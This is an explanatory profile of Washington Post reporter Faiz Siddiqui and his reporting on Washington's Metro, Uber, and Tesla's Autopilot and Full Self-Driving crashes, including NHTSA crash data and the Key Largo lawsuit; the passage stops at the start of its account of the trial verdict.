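# Faiz Siddiqui: the Washington Post reporter on Tesla, Elon Musk and self-driving cars

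## From Washington's Metro to Tesla: his career at The Washington Post

Faiz Siddiqui is a technology reporter at *The Washington Post* known for covering Elon Musk and the software that steers cars made by Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, while a human driver watches. He joined the paper as an intern in 2015, covered transport in the Washington area for nearly four years, and moved to the technology desk in San Francisco in March 2019. His later work, much of it with colleagues, includes investigations of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla seldom answers critical coverage, but it issued a public rebuttal to one of the *Post*'s Autopilot stories, as Armstrong reported in *Tesla Takes a Stand*. Siddiqui's book, *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk*, came out on 22 April 2025.

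### Student reporting in Nebraska

Siddiqui grew up outside Cincinnati and earned a journalism degree at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, where he won an unusual number of student prizes. Most came from the Hearst Journalism Awards, a contest for accredited American journalism schools funded by the William Randolph Hearst Foundation. In the 2013 awards, he placed third in feature writing and fourth in sports writing, then was a runner-up in writing at the national championship in San Francisco, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College of Journalism and Mass Communications places fourth in Hearst Journalism Awards* (2013). In February 2014, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2014) announced that he had placed fifth in sports writing for "Astronomical Odds". He had reported the story, about a 16-year-old whose hopes of playing Major League Baseball went wrong after three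 wild pitches, on a student trip to the Dominican Republic.

His most successful student piece was "Saving Sisay", about a seven-year-old with a congenital spine disease who had reconstructive surgery in Ghana in 2015. It took first place in Hearst feature writing and sent him back to the national championship as a finalist. He had graduated and was interning at the *Post* by the time the University of Nebraska–Lincoln published *UNL CoJMC places fourth in the nation in Hearst Journalism Awards Program*. "Saving Sisay" also won a regional Mark of Excellence award for 2014 work from the Society of Professional Journalists, in the region covering Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska. His "Deaths a shock to Saco, Maine" won another for the same year, for breaking news. The university's *UNL wins 10 SPJ Mark of Excellence Awards* lists both.

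Miami Book Fair's author biography, *Faiz Siddiqui*, mentions that the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing has recognized his work, but does not give a year or name a story. It also mentions that his writing has appeared in *The Boston Globe* and on the public radio network NPR.

### The local desk: Metro and an Uber driver

After the internship, Siddiqui covered transportation for the *Post*'s Local section, mainly Metro, Washington's rail system, during a bad period for the system. On 12 January 2015, electrical arcing at a third-rail insulator filled a Yellow Line train with smoke as it left L'Enfant Plaza station. One passenger died and more than 80 others went to hospital with breathing problems, Washingtonian reported that June, when the Federal Transit Administration published its review of the system. The federal reviewers called for dozens of changes and found that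 Metro needed maintenance across the whole network and much better management at every level. Metro did not even have a full-time general manager at the time.

On 3 May 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, met to present its findings on the probable cause of the smoke incident. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, said that little had changed at Metro since the incident, more than a year earlier. METRO Magazine's *NTSB report criticizes D.C. Metro, first-responders, FTA on fatal smoke incident* (2016) took the remark from the *Post*'s coverage.

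Siddiqui arrived after the accident and covered the repair effort and why it was going badly. Three *Post* editors described his method in a note, published by the trade site Talking Biz News, announcing his later move to the technology desk. He asked Metro officials about safety, the editors wrote, and "when they declined to give him satisfactory answers, he tracked down documents that did." They said his work helped explain why the system struggled to get commuters to their jobs on time. Safety and punctuality are connected because a railway that has put off maintenance has to slow or stop trains when parts fail.

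The note is decent evidence of how he worked. But because it is a send-off for a colleague and identifies no particular document or article, it is weak evidence of how much he alone uncovered. Federal investigators had established the main failures themselves. Internal papers can add to a public inquiry by showing how an agency runs from day to day and what its managers would rather not discuss.

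His local beat extended beyond trains. He covered the gunman who came to Northwest Washington to "investigate" Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory, and wrote about new alternatives to public transport, such as ride-hailing, dockless bicycles and electric scooters. One of the ride-hailing stories got national attention. In early 2017, at the height of the #DeleteUber boycott campaign, the *Post* reported that Terry Jones, the pastor who had tried to organise an international day of Quran burning in 2010, was driving for Uber in Florida. Jones burned a copy in 2011, and the riots that followed abroad left 20 people dead, including United Nations workers.

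The *Post*'s editors credit Siddiqui with breaking the story. It began with a tip from a passenger, according to Splinter's *Hate preacher Terry Jones, whose burning of the Qur'an got people killed*, and then relied largely on what Jones himself said. He admitted carrying a gun while he drove, and he had spoken openly to passengers about his views on Islam. The gun was a 9mm pistol that he said he kept for self-defence, and having it broke Uber's ban on firearms, as Arab News' *Preachers of hate* later noted. Jones seemed surprised that the company had taken him on. "I don't know how much research they do," he told the *Post*.

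Uber cut off his access to the app and said it was looking into the matter. In its statement, as Splinter printed it, the company cited the rule against discrimination but did not mention the gun.

Jones confirmed the damaging facts himself, so the story is very strong evidence about him. It is weaker evidence about Uber's screening. Missing a driver whom a quick web search would have flagged is embarrassing, but a single case can't show how often that happened. The editors said only that the incident "raised questions" about driver screening.

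### The technology desk and its vocabulary

Siddiqui started on the Business desk on 18 March 2019, as part of the technology team in San Francisco. The editors defined the job as "covering automation and future of transportation". They named Uber, Waymo and Tesla as companies to cover, and also wanted stories on how robots and automation were affecting factories, hospitals, offices and shops.

Siddiqui's Tesla stories depend on some technical terms. A *driver-assistance system* steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, which means that software drives passengers with nobody at the wheel, within the areas and conditions for which the company designed it. A Tesla running a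 Level 2 system still needs a human driver, who may have almost nothing to do for half an hour and must then react within a second or two.

*Autopilot* is Tesla's basic driver-assistance system. It keeps a set distance from the car ahead and holds the lane, and Tesla intends the steering feature for highways without cross traffic. *Full Self-Driving*, or FSD, is a more advanced package that costs extra. It also works on city streets, where it must handle traffic lights, intersections and pedestrians. Despite the name, the driver must supervise it in every version Siddiqui's stories cover.

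A recent death shows why the distinction between assisting and driving is hard to apply after a crash. A Tesla Model Y making a left turn killed a teacher and mother of five, and Tesla confirmed that FSD was active, according to *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026). That does not settle whether the software made the fatal mistake, whether the driver had time to correct it, or whether the driver had stopped paying attention. Tesla has the video, which would help answer these questions.

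The regulator in such cases is the *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, or NHTSA (pronounced "nitsa"). Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve cars or their software before they go on sale. It investigates suspected defects afterwards and oversees recalls. Tesla can often carry out a recall by sending a software update over the air, without a visit to a garage. The NTSB, whose chairman had criticised Metro, also investigates some car crashes, but it can only recommend action, not compel it as NHTSA can.

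It used that power in June 2021, when it ordered carmakers to report crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated system was in use. This *crash-reporting order* covers any system that was running at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the driver grabbed the wheel or the software handed back control a moment before the collision. The order also gave reporters a national list of such crashes, which they had lacked. The list was compiled from the companies' own reports, and the *Post* later drew on it for its counts of Autopilot crashes.

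### Who got the money from higher Uber fares

In his first years in San Francisco, Siddiqui wrote a lot about Uber. Some of his stories covered how the celebrations of its stock-market debut got out of hand, and others covered the driver shortage of 2021.

Siddiqui reported in the *Post* in June 2021 that Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, had spent years using driver bonuses and rider discounts to keep cars nearby and prices competitive. This stopped working during the pandemic, when drivers stayed home, some because they feared the virus and others because they doubted there would be enough passengers, and prices rose sharply. *The Ways the Pandemic Have Reshaped Uber and Lyft* (Low, 2021) reposted his account with a comment on the competition for labour, noting that Amazon was offering $17 an hour plus bonuses and overtime, while a ride-hailing driver's income was uncertain.

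Siddiqui's reporting showed that the steep fares during the driver shortage "were not benefiting workers", according to his editors' later summary. But Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that driver earnings were at "historically elevated levels", and Lyft's finance chief, Brian Roberts, spoke of record earnings for drivers in most US cities. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology companies, compared those statements with accounts from drivers, who said that much of the extra money never reached them.

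The pay formula explains how that could happen. Both companies paid drivers for the time and distance of a ride, with a bonus when demand surged, and most of the fare usually went to the company. In an invented example, a passenger pays $30 for a trip that earns the driver $12 for time and distance. If scarcity pushes the fare to $45 and the driver's bonus is $3, the driver now gets $15, while the company's part rises from $18 to $30. The driver's share has fallen from 40 per cent to a third. The shortage also meant that drivers had to travel farther to reach each passenger, according to The Markup.

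Both accounts could be right, because the executives were talking about the level of earnings, and the drivers about their share of the fare and the work it took to earn it. The drivers' account still counts against the companies, because a passenger paying 50 percent more might reasonably assume that most of the increase went to the driver. Interviews with drivers can show that this assumption was wrong in particular cases, but measuring how wrong it was across a whole city would require records of what riders paid and drivers received for each trip, which the companies held.

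### From one company among many to a beat of his own

On 21 February 2024 the *Post* moved Siddiqui to its business investigations team, where he was to "continue to explore the vast empire of Elon Musk", according to the editors' note published in *Siddiqui joins Washington Post biz investigations team* (Roush, 2024). The editors praised him and cited his coverage of Musk's purchase of Twitter and his recent work on flaws in Autopilot and FSD. Most of the crash investigations were team efforts with several bylines. The editors also mentioned his first book, on Musk's management and business practices, which was due from St. Martin's Press in 2025.

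A year later, Siddiqui's beat followed Musk to Washington. By 24 February 2025, he was covering the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort under Musk (Roush, 2025, *Washington Post tech reporter Siddiqui to cover DOGE*). He was again writing about the workings of government, as he had when he started out by getting documents out of a transit agency.

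The latest dated evidence of his position is from December 3, 2026, when *傲慢の帝国 イーロン・マスクを止められなかった世界*, the Japanese edition of *Hubris Maximus*, went on sale. Its publisher, Jitsugyo no Nihon Sha (実業之日本社), describes Siddiqui as a *Washington Post* reporter who has followed Musk for many years.

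## Counting Autopilot crashes and tracing the removal of radar

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop fitting radar to new cars, and it soon began switching off the radar in cars already on the road. Siddiqui reported in *How Elon Musk knocked Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' off course* (*Post*, March 2023) that Musk wanted to cut costs while supply chains were failing, and singled out the radar sensor. Musk argued that the cars' eight cameras should be enough.

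### The argument over radar

A car's radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. If that object is moving towards or away from the car, the echo's frequency shifts slightly, which gives the object's relative speed. Glare does not affect radar, and rain and darkness affect it much less than they affect a camera. But ordinary car radar gives a coarse picture. It detects metal bridges and road signs as well as stopped lorries, and may not show which of them is in the lane. A camera captures far more detail, but software has to recognise what is in the image and work out how far away it is.

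Former employees told Siddiqui that some Tesla engineers were "aghast" at the plan. They feared that raindrops or bright sunlight on the cameras would cause basic perception errors and lead to crashes. They asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it, but Musk overruled them. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* exaggerated the story a little by writing that "a significant number" of engineers had objected. The *Post* had written "some" and given no figure.

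Musk had a technical reason as well as a financial one. Around the time of the decision, he said that cameras combined with very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that "such a radar does not exist", according to Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* (2023). The argument is reasonable, because when a radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them, and a poor radar can make that choice worse. Musk's low opinion of the sensors can also explain why Tesla switched off ones that customers had already paid for, which cost can't explain. By 2023 Tesla was fitting a new high-resolution radar alongside its latest computer.

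But the engineers doubted that cameras alone were good enough in 2021, and none of this, including the better radar two years later, shows that they were.

The sourcing is good enough for some of the story's claims but not for others. Siddiqui drew on nearly a dozen former employees and test drivers, safety officials and other experts. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously because they feared retribution, and readers can't tell which of them worked on radar and which had only heard about the dispute. John Bernal, a former employee who gave his name, had tested the software for Tesla. The company fired him in February 2022 after he posted videos of Full Self-Driving, alleging that he had used the technology improperly. He may have had a grievance, but his account was specific. He said engineers built invisible barriers into the software to keep cars on San Francisco's winding Lombard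 Street after a YouTuber filmed a Tesla struggling there.

The *Post* also reviewed documents, but the ones it mentioned were not about radar; they concerned Tesla engineers whom Musk had moved to Twitter. Musk and Tesla did not respond to its questions. Musk's remarks to Electrek confirm the decision and his view of the sensor, so the account of the disagreement is believable. But recollections can't establish whether the decision caused more crashes.

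### Phantom braking

The best public numbers on what happened next come from complaints about "phantom braking", when a car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there. The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (2022) analyzed NHTSA records and found 107 such complaints in three months, or about 36 a month, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, or about 1.5 a month. Many owners said their cars braked for oncoming trucks on two-lane roads. One owner, an Uber driver, said his car slowed from 25 mph to 15 mph because of a plastic bag.

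Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed a badly set threshold for deciding when an obstacle is real. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows, and if it is too high, the car drives into things. Other companies check different types of sensor against each other. If, for example, camera software wrongly reports an obstacle in one scene out of 1,000, and radar does the same for unrelated reasons, a car that brakes only when both agree will brake for nothing in one scene out of a million. It will also fail to brake whenever either sensor misses a real obstacle, so the engineers still have to choose how far to trust each one.

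There is a plausible mechanism, and the timing fits, but it fits other causes too. Tesla recalled a version of Full Self-Driving in October 2021 because a software update had made its emergency braking oversensitive, and complaints rose sharply after that recall. The testing programme for Full Self-Driving was also growing from thousands of drivers to tens of thousands. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, thought that the loss of radar was a big part of Tesla's trouble but not the only cause. She had criticised Tesla's approach before, and had recused herself from Tesla matters at the agency. Tesla has the records needed for a proper test, which would compare crashes and false braking per mile in the same cars before and after the company switched off their radar.

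Later in February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 cars, citing 354 complaints over nine months, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. But about 250 complaints had reached the agency in the two weeks after the *Post*'s story, so publicity probably produced much of that total. The owners may well have been telling the truth and not have known before where to complain, but the total is a poor guide to how fast the problem was growing. The *Post*'s count of 107 is a better guide because those complaints came in before the story, although NHTSA does not verify complaints individually.

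Phantom braking, when a car brakes for no reason, is most dangerous to whoever is behind it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* covers two cases in which Teslas had stopped completely on freeways before the impact. The stops don't prove phantom braking, but owners feared this outcome in 2022.

### The 736 crashes

On 10 June 2023, Siddiqui and Jeremy B. Merrill, a data reporter at the *Post*, published *17 fatalities, 736 crashes*. They found 736 crashes in the United States since 2019 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance. Seventeen were fatal, 11 of them since May 2022. Siddiqui credited Merrill in his post announcing the figures but didn't say how they divided the work. Common Dreams reproduced the post in *Tesla Leads Industry for Crashes and Deaths Involving Driver-Assistance Tech*.

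The numbers came from the files that NHTSA publishes under its crash-reporting order. Carmakers send updates after their first report of a crash, so an analyst has to avoid counting the same crash twice. The duty to report starts when a company learns of a crash, so the files can include crashes from before the order. But the data for 2019 and 2020 are incomplete, so any rise measured from those years is partly a rise in reporting.

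Although the headline refers only to Autopilot, the 736 crashes include some involving Full Self-Driving. Tesla had asked NHTSA not to disclose the software version, so Siddiqui and Merrill could not tell which system was on in the fatal crashes. In some reports, it was unknown whether either system was on.

Siddiqui's post said the crashes had nearly tripled in a year. Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Autopilot Behind More Crashes* noted that a similar tally in summer 2022 was below 300, so the arithmetic is roughly right. But these are running totals, which can only rise. A later count by the electric-car site Electrek, summarised by the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (2026), shows a serious but much smaller increase of 45 per cent, from 180 crashes in the first half of 2022 to 261 in the first half of 2023.

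Cummings drew the strongest conclusion from the *Post*'s data. She said that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set", a remark her university repeated in *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023). She thought a likely cause was that Tesla had made Full Self-Driving available to almost anybody. She was also concerned about the number of deaths relative to all the crashes, which was 17 out of 736, or 2.3 per cent. But the order covered driver-assistance crashes only if they were fairly serious, for example if an airbag went off or someone went to hospital. Leaving out minor crashes raises the share that are fatal, however good or bad the software is, so this percentage is weak support for her conclusion, though she may still be right.

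Four of the 17 fatal crashes involved a motorcycle. In one, in Utah, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a Harley-Davidson from behind shortly after 1 a.m. A motorcycle club, Leather and Lace MC, reposted the whole story under another remark by Cummings: "It's very dangerous for motorcycles to be around Teslas." The files are most useful for finding patterns like this, since four cases in a similar setting can point investigators towards a possible defect even if nobody knows how many miles the cars have driven.

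NHTSA told the *Post* that a report of a crash with driver assistance in use does not by itself mean the technology caused it. The story opens with a crash that shows why. In March 2023 a Model Y, allegedly on Autopilot, hit 17-year-old Tillman Mitchell at 45 mph as he got off a school bus in North Carolina. The bus had its stop sign out and its red lights flashing, but the car never slowed. Mitchell survived with a fractured neck and a broken leg. According to the authorities, the driver had fixed weights to the steering wheel so that Autopilot would register a pair of hands. The driver had defeated the safeguard, but a weight was enough to do it, and the car still drove at a child beside a stopped school bus. The tally counts this as one crash and does not separate the driver's role from the car's.

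Teslas also accounted for about nine in ten of the 807 crashes the industry had reported, with Subaru second at 23. Siddiqui and Merrill attribute this to the larger number of Teslas using such systems and the wider range of conditions in which Tesla encourages drivers to use them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives another reason. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Tesla's cars upload data after a collision, so a company with worse data could have more unreported crashes and look safer.

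### From a count to a rate

The *Post* reported that Full Self-Driving had grown from roughly 12,000 users just over a year before the story to almost 400,000 by the time it ran. If one car in 1,000 crashed each year while using the software, that growth would raise the annual count from 12 crashes to 400 with no change in the software's safety. Koopman raised this problem in the *Post*'s story, saying that the high number of crashes was a cause for concern but might reflect a much larger number of miles driven.

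Ryan Cooper of *The American Prospect* divided the 17 deaths by the 150 million miles that Musk said Full Self-Driving had covered, and got 11.3 deaths per 100 million miles, against 1.35 for all American traffic. The blog Pixel Envy discussed the result in *Tesla's 'Self-Driving' System Is Likely Involved in Fatal Crashes More Often*. The calculation doesn't work because it includes deaths involving Autopilot but only the miles driven on Full Self-Driving. If Full Self-Driving was on in just two of the 17 crashes, the rate drops to 1.3, about the national average. Two is plausible, because *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, a volunteer record by Tesla Deaths that also covers other countries, listed 65 Autopilot deaths through October 2025 and linked only two of them to Full Self-Driving. The real number of Full Self-Driving deaths could be higher, given how much Tesla redacts.

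Tesla does have the mileage data, and it published averages for the last quarter of 2022 in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), its rebuttal to a later *Post* story.

| | Miles per crash | Crashes per million miles | Compared with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas using Autopilot | 4.85 million | 0.21 | 1 |
| Teslas not using Autopilot | 1.40 million | 0.71 | 3.5 times as many |
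| All US cars | 652,000 | 1.53 | 7.4 times as many |

The 7.4 ratio is more impressive but less informative, because even with Autopilot off, Teslas crashed less than half as often as the average American car, a difference Autopilot can't explain. Teslas are newer than most cars on the road and come with automatic emergency braking. The definitions of a crash also differ. Tesla counts collisions that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure relies on police-reported crashes, which include many milder ones.

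Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of these problems, but it doesn't account for the type of road. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer because there are few junctions and no pedestrians. In an invented example, a driver crashes once every 5 million miles on highways and once every 1 million on city streets, with or without Autopilot. If 95 per cent of the driver's Autopilot miles are on highways, but only 30 per cent of the other miles are, the driver crashes once every 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and once every 1.3 million without it. The difference in roads alone makes Autopilot look 3.2 times safer, which is most of Tesla's figure of 3.5.

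Autopilot might still reduce crashes. Tesla could show this by publishing crash rates on the same kinds of road with the system on and off. In March 2023, the company claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving crashed at no more than a fifth of the normal rate. Siddiqui and Merrill similarly pointed out that nobody could test this claim without Tesla's detailed data.

### The count since 2023

The *Post*'s total is now out of date. By July 2026 Electrek's count had reached 3,763 Tesla crashes, about five times the *Post*'s total, according to 快科技. There were 1,043 in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026, up 73 per cent on the same period a year earlier. In July 2026 there were 236, four of them fatal, Lambert reported in *Tesla's record month* (2026). Counts for the latest months tend to rise as late reports arrive.

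The reporting rule has also changed. When the *Post* published, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. Since 16 June 2025 they have had five days. A driver-assistance crash also no longer counts just because a vehicle was towed away, according to a footnote in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The newer counts therefore leave out some crashes that the *Post*'s total would have included and, if anything, understate the growth since then.

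In May 2026 NHTSA rejected suggestions that it also collect mileage. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a programme for comparing technologies. The agency can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. It expects about 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year from all manufacturers and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

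Companies may still ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions the system is designed for. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this can hide critical details. Tesla had redacted 99.9 per cent of its crash narratives by Electrek's count, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted very little. NHTSA sees the full reports but looks closely at only a few crashes. It had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla driver-assistance crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

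Reporters have started to identify the crashes behind the redactions. Lambert did so in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), and Hill and Parkinson added to the list in November 2026 with *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Crash rates are still disputed. Tesla now advertises nine times fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than with human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a critical newsletter, counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbags deployed from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. Motorhead concludes that the crash rate rose, which is true if the cars drove less than 2.7 times as many miles as a year earlier. But the public files still don't separate Autopilot from Full Self-Driving, so anyone who divides these crashes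 by Full Self-Driving miles repeats Cooper's mistake.

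## Reconstructing individual crashes: Key Largo, Evergreen and Delray Beach

In late 2023, Siddiqui and several colleagues at the *Post* began reconstructing Tesla crashes one at a time. This let them investigate details missing from the national files, such as where the driver was looking and what the car's cameras had picked up. They used interviews, police video, court files and data from the cars. Trisha Thadani often had the first byline, and Rachel Lerman, Imogen Piper, Irfan Uraizee and Whitney Shefte also worked on the investigations.

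The October 2023 story covered the last 11 seconds before a crash in Delray Beach, Florida. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner's Model 3, with Autopilot on, drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. *Elon Musk* (2023), a DSHR's Blog post by a long-standing critic of Tesla, called the story "extraordinarily detailed". Lawyers for Banner's family argued that Tesla's marketing had made drivers complacent, while Tesla held that the driver is always responsible. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that Banner's estate could not seek punitive damages because it had not shown the level of negligence they require (Kuntz, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, but it gave Tesla a useful precedent for the Key Largo case.

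### Key Largo: Autopilot on the wrong kind of road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, pulled off a road near Key Largo, Florida, and got out of their Chevrolet Tahoe to look at the stars. George McGee was driving towards them in a Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction, and the car went past five yellow warning signs, a flashing light and a stop sign before it hit the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

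The *Post* obtained the Tesla's own video and the police body-camera footage, in which a shaken McGee says he was "driving on cruise". In its story of 10 December 2023, *Tesla drivers run Autopilot where it's not intended*, the *Post* looked beyond the driver's distraction and asked why Autopilot worked at all on a road so unlike the divided highways Tesla intended it for.

The reporters searched two federal databases, legal records and other public documents, and identified at least eight fatal or serious crashes between 2016 and 2023 on roads where Autopilot could not reliably operate. According to VnExpress's summary of the findings, Tesla could technically restrict Autopilot by location but had taken few definitive steps to do so. With this kind of restriction, called geofencing, the software checks the car's location and keeps Autopilot from switching on outside approved roads. The eight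 crashes show that Autopilot could be used on roads it wasn't suited to and that people died there, but, like the national counts, they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

Tesla replied on X the next day. Its main points about the crash were:

- McGee accepted responsibility. He told police, "I expect to be the driver and be responsible for this", and later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. Tesla accused the *Post* of having the police statement and leaving this part out.
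- The victims' side sued McGee first and settled with him before pursuing Tesla. McGee himself never blamed the company or sued it.
- The complaint against Tesla did not mention complacency or the operational design domain. It did accuse McGee of driving carelessly or recklessly through the junction.
- Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, the speed limit, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to hold 60 mph. This overrode the braking, and the car displayed a warning: "Cruise control will not brake."

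Tesla's best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which prevented the car from braking. Someone who knows only that Autopilot was on would expect the car to have tried to stop. Tesla also seems to have been closer on the speed, which the *Post* gave as about 70 mph and Claims Journal (2026) later put at about 62.

But none of this explains why Autopilot was available on a road that ended at a stop sign. Even if McGee is mostly to blame, as he admits, Tesla could still have sold a system that was too easy to misuse. The point about the complaint may have been accurate in December 2023, but the plaintiffs later amended their claims, and by the trial the missing geofence was one of their main arguments.

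### The recall two days later

On 12 December 2023, two days after the *Post*'s story, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered all the cars it had built with Autopilot, just over two million. There is no evidence that the story caused the recall. NHTSA had already discussed its findings with Tesla several times that quarter.

The findings came from investigation EA22002, which NHTSA opened in June 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing report, describes an analysis of 956 crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or the other vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering feature, and in 145 it left a slippery road.

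NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while its checks on the driver's attention were weak. This produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These findings support the *Post*'s general argument much better than the Key Largo crash alone does, because NHTSA examined hundreds of cases and had data from the manufacturer.

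Tesla's remedy was to improve the warnings and reduce "mode confusion", which is when a driver is wrong about which functions are on. It did not include a geofence. When NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

### How a hacker recovered the collision snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer compresses its camera and sensor data into a file, called a collision snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video showing what the software had detected and the car's planned path. For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot from the Key Largo crash.

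In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (August 2025), Thadani and Siddiqui explained how the plaintiffs got the data. Electrek had already reported the dispute over the data, but Thadani and Siddiqui were the first to report a hacker's role in it.

McGee's car had uploaded the snapshot moments after the crash, and Tesla's server had confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. Data marked this way usually stays in place until the computer writes something else over it, so recovery was possible. But switching the computer on was risky, because a software update could overwrite the evidence.

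About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot computer and its central display unit to a Tesla service centre. A Tesla technician copied what he could onto a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

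The plaintiffs started asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got both units back from the Highway Patrol. They turned to a hacker known on X as greentheonly, who had spent years taking data off wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The hacker strongly opposed this, telling the *Post* it was exactly what he would advise if he wanted to destroy evidence.

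That October, he plugged a forensic copy of the computer's contents into his laptop at a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the server's confirmation. Tesla later conceded that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. An engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the company's central copy.

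The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), dated 14 April, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold the data, but she called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

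The test for bad faith was demanding, so her ruling doesn't prove that Tesla's conduct was accidental. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Adam Boumel, still thinks it was intentional. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the *Post* that the company had been "clumsy". Still, the case isn't a finding that Tesla hid evidence, though Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* cited it as one in July 2026. The article reported that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but an earlier Electrek article shows that a different judge, Michael Robinson, issued that order in another wrongful-death suit.

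### What the car detected, and when

The jury saw a video that the hacker made from the snapshot. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the planned path running straight through the Tahoe.

At 60 mph a car covers 88 feet a second, so the first detection came about 1.9 seconds before impact and the second about 1.3 seconds. If a distracted driver needs 1.5 seconds to look up and get a foot on the brake, the car travels 132 feet in that time. A warning at 170 feet would have left McGee 38 feet to brake, far too little to stop, and with a warning at 116 feet he would have hit before reaching the brake. Software that braked immediately could have used the full 170 feet, and might have stopped the car or at least made the collision much less violent.

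Smith argued that the video helped Tesla because it showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The detection distances can't confirm or refute this, because they show when the software recognised the objects, not when a person could have seen them. An attentive driver would also have had the warning signs and the flashing light as cues, but the distances don't show how early those were visible from the driver's seat at night.

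The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, drew the opposite conclusion, that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. His side also claimed that other logs showed the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 60 mph, that would be about four seconds, enough time for a warning to be of some use. But car radar also detects harmless metal objects, so an echo at 350 feet does not mean the software had identified an obstacle.

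### The verdict

Before the trial, Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. Fortune (2025) reported that she let the jury consider the car's design and Tesla's warnings, and that she allowed it to consider punitive damages because she thought a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life".

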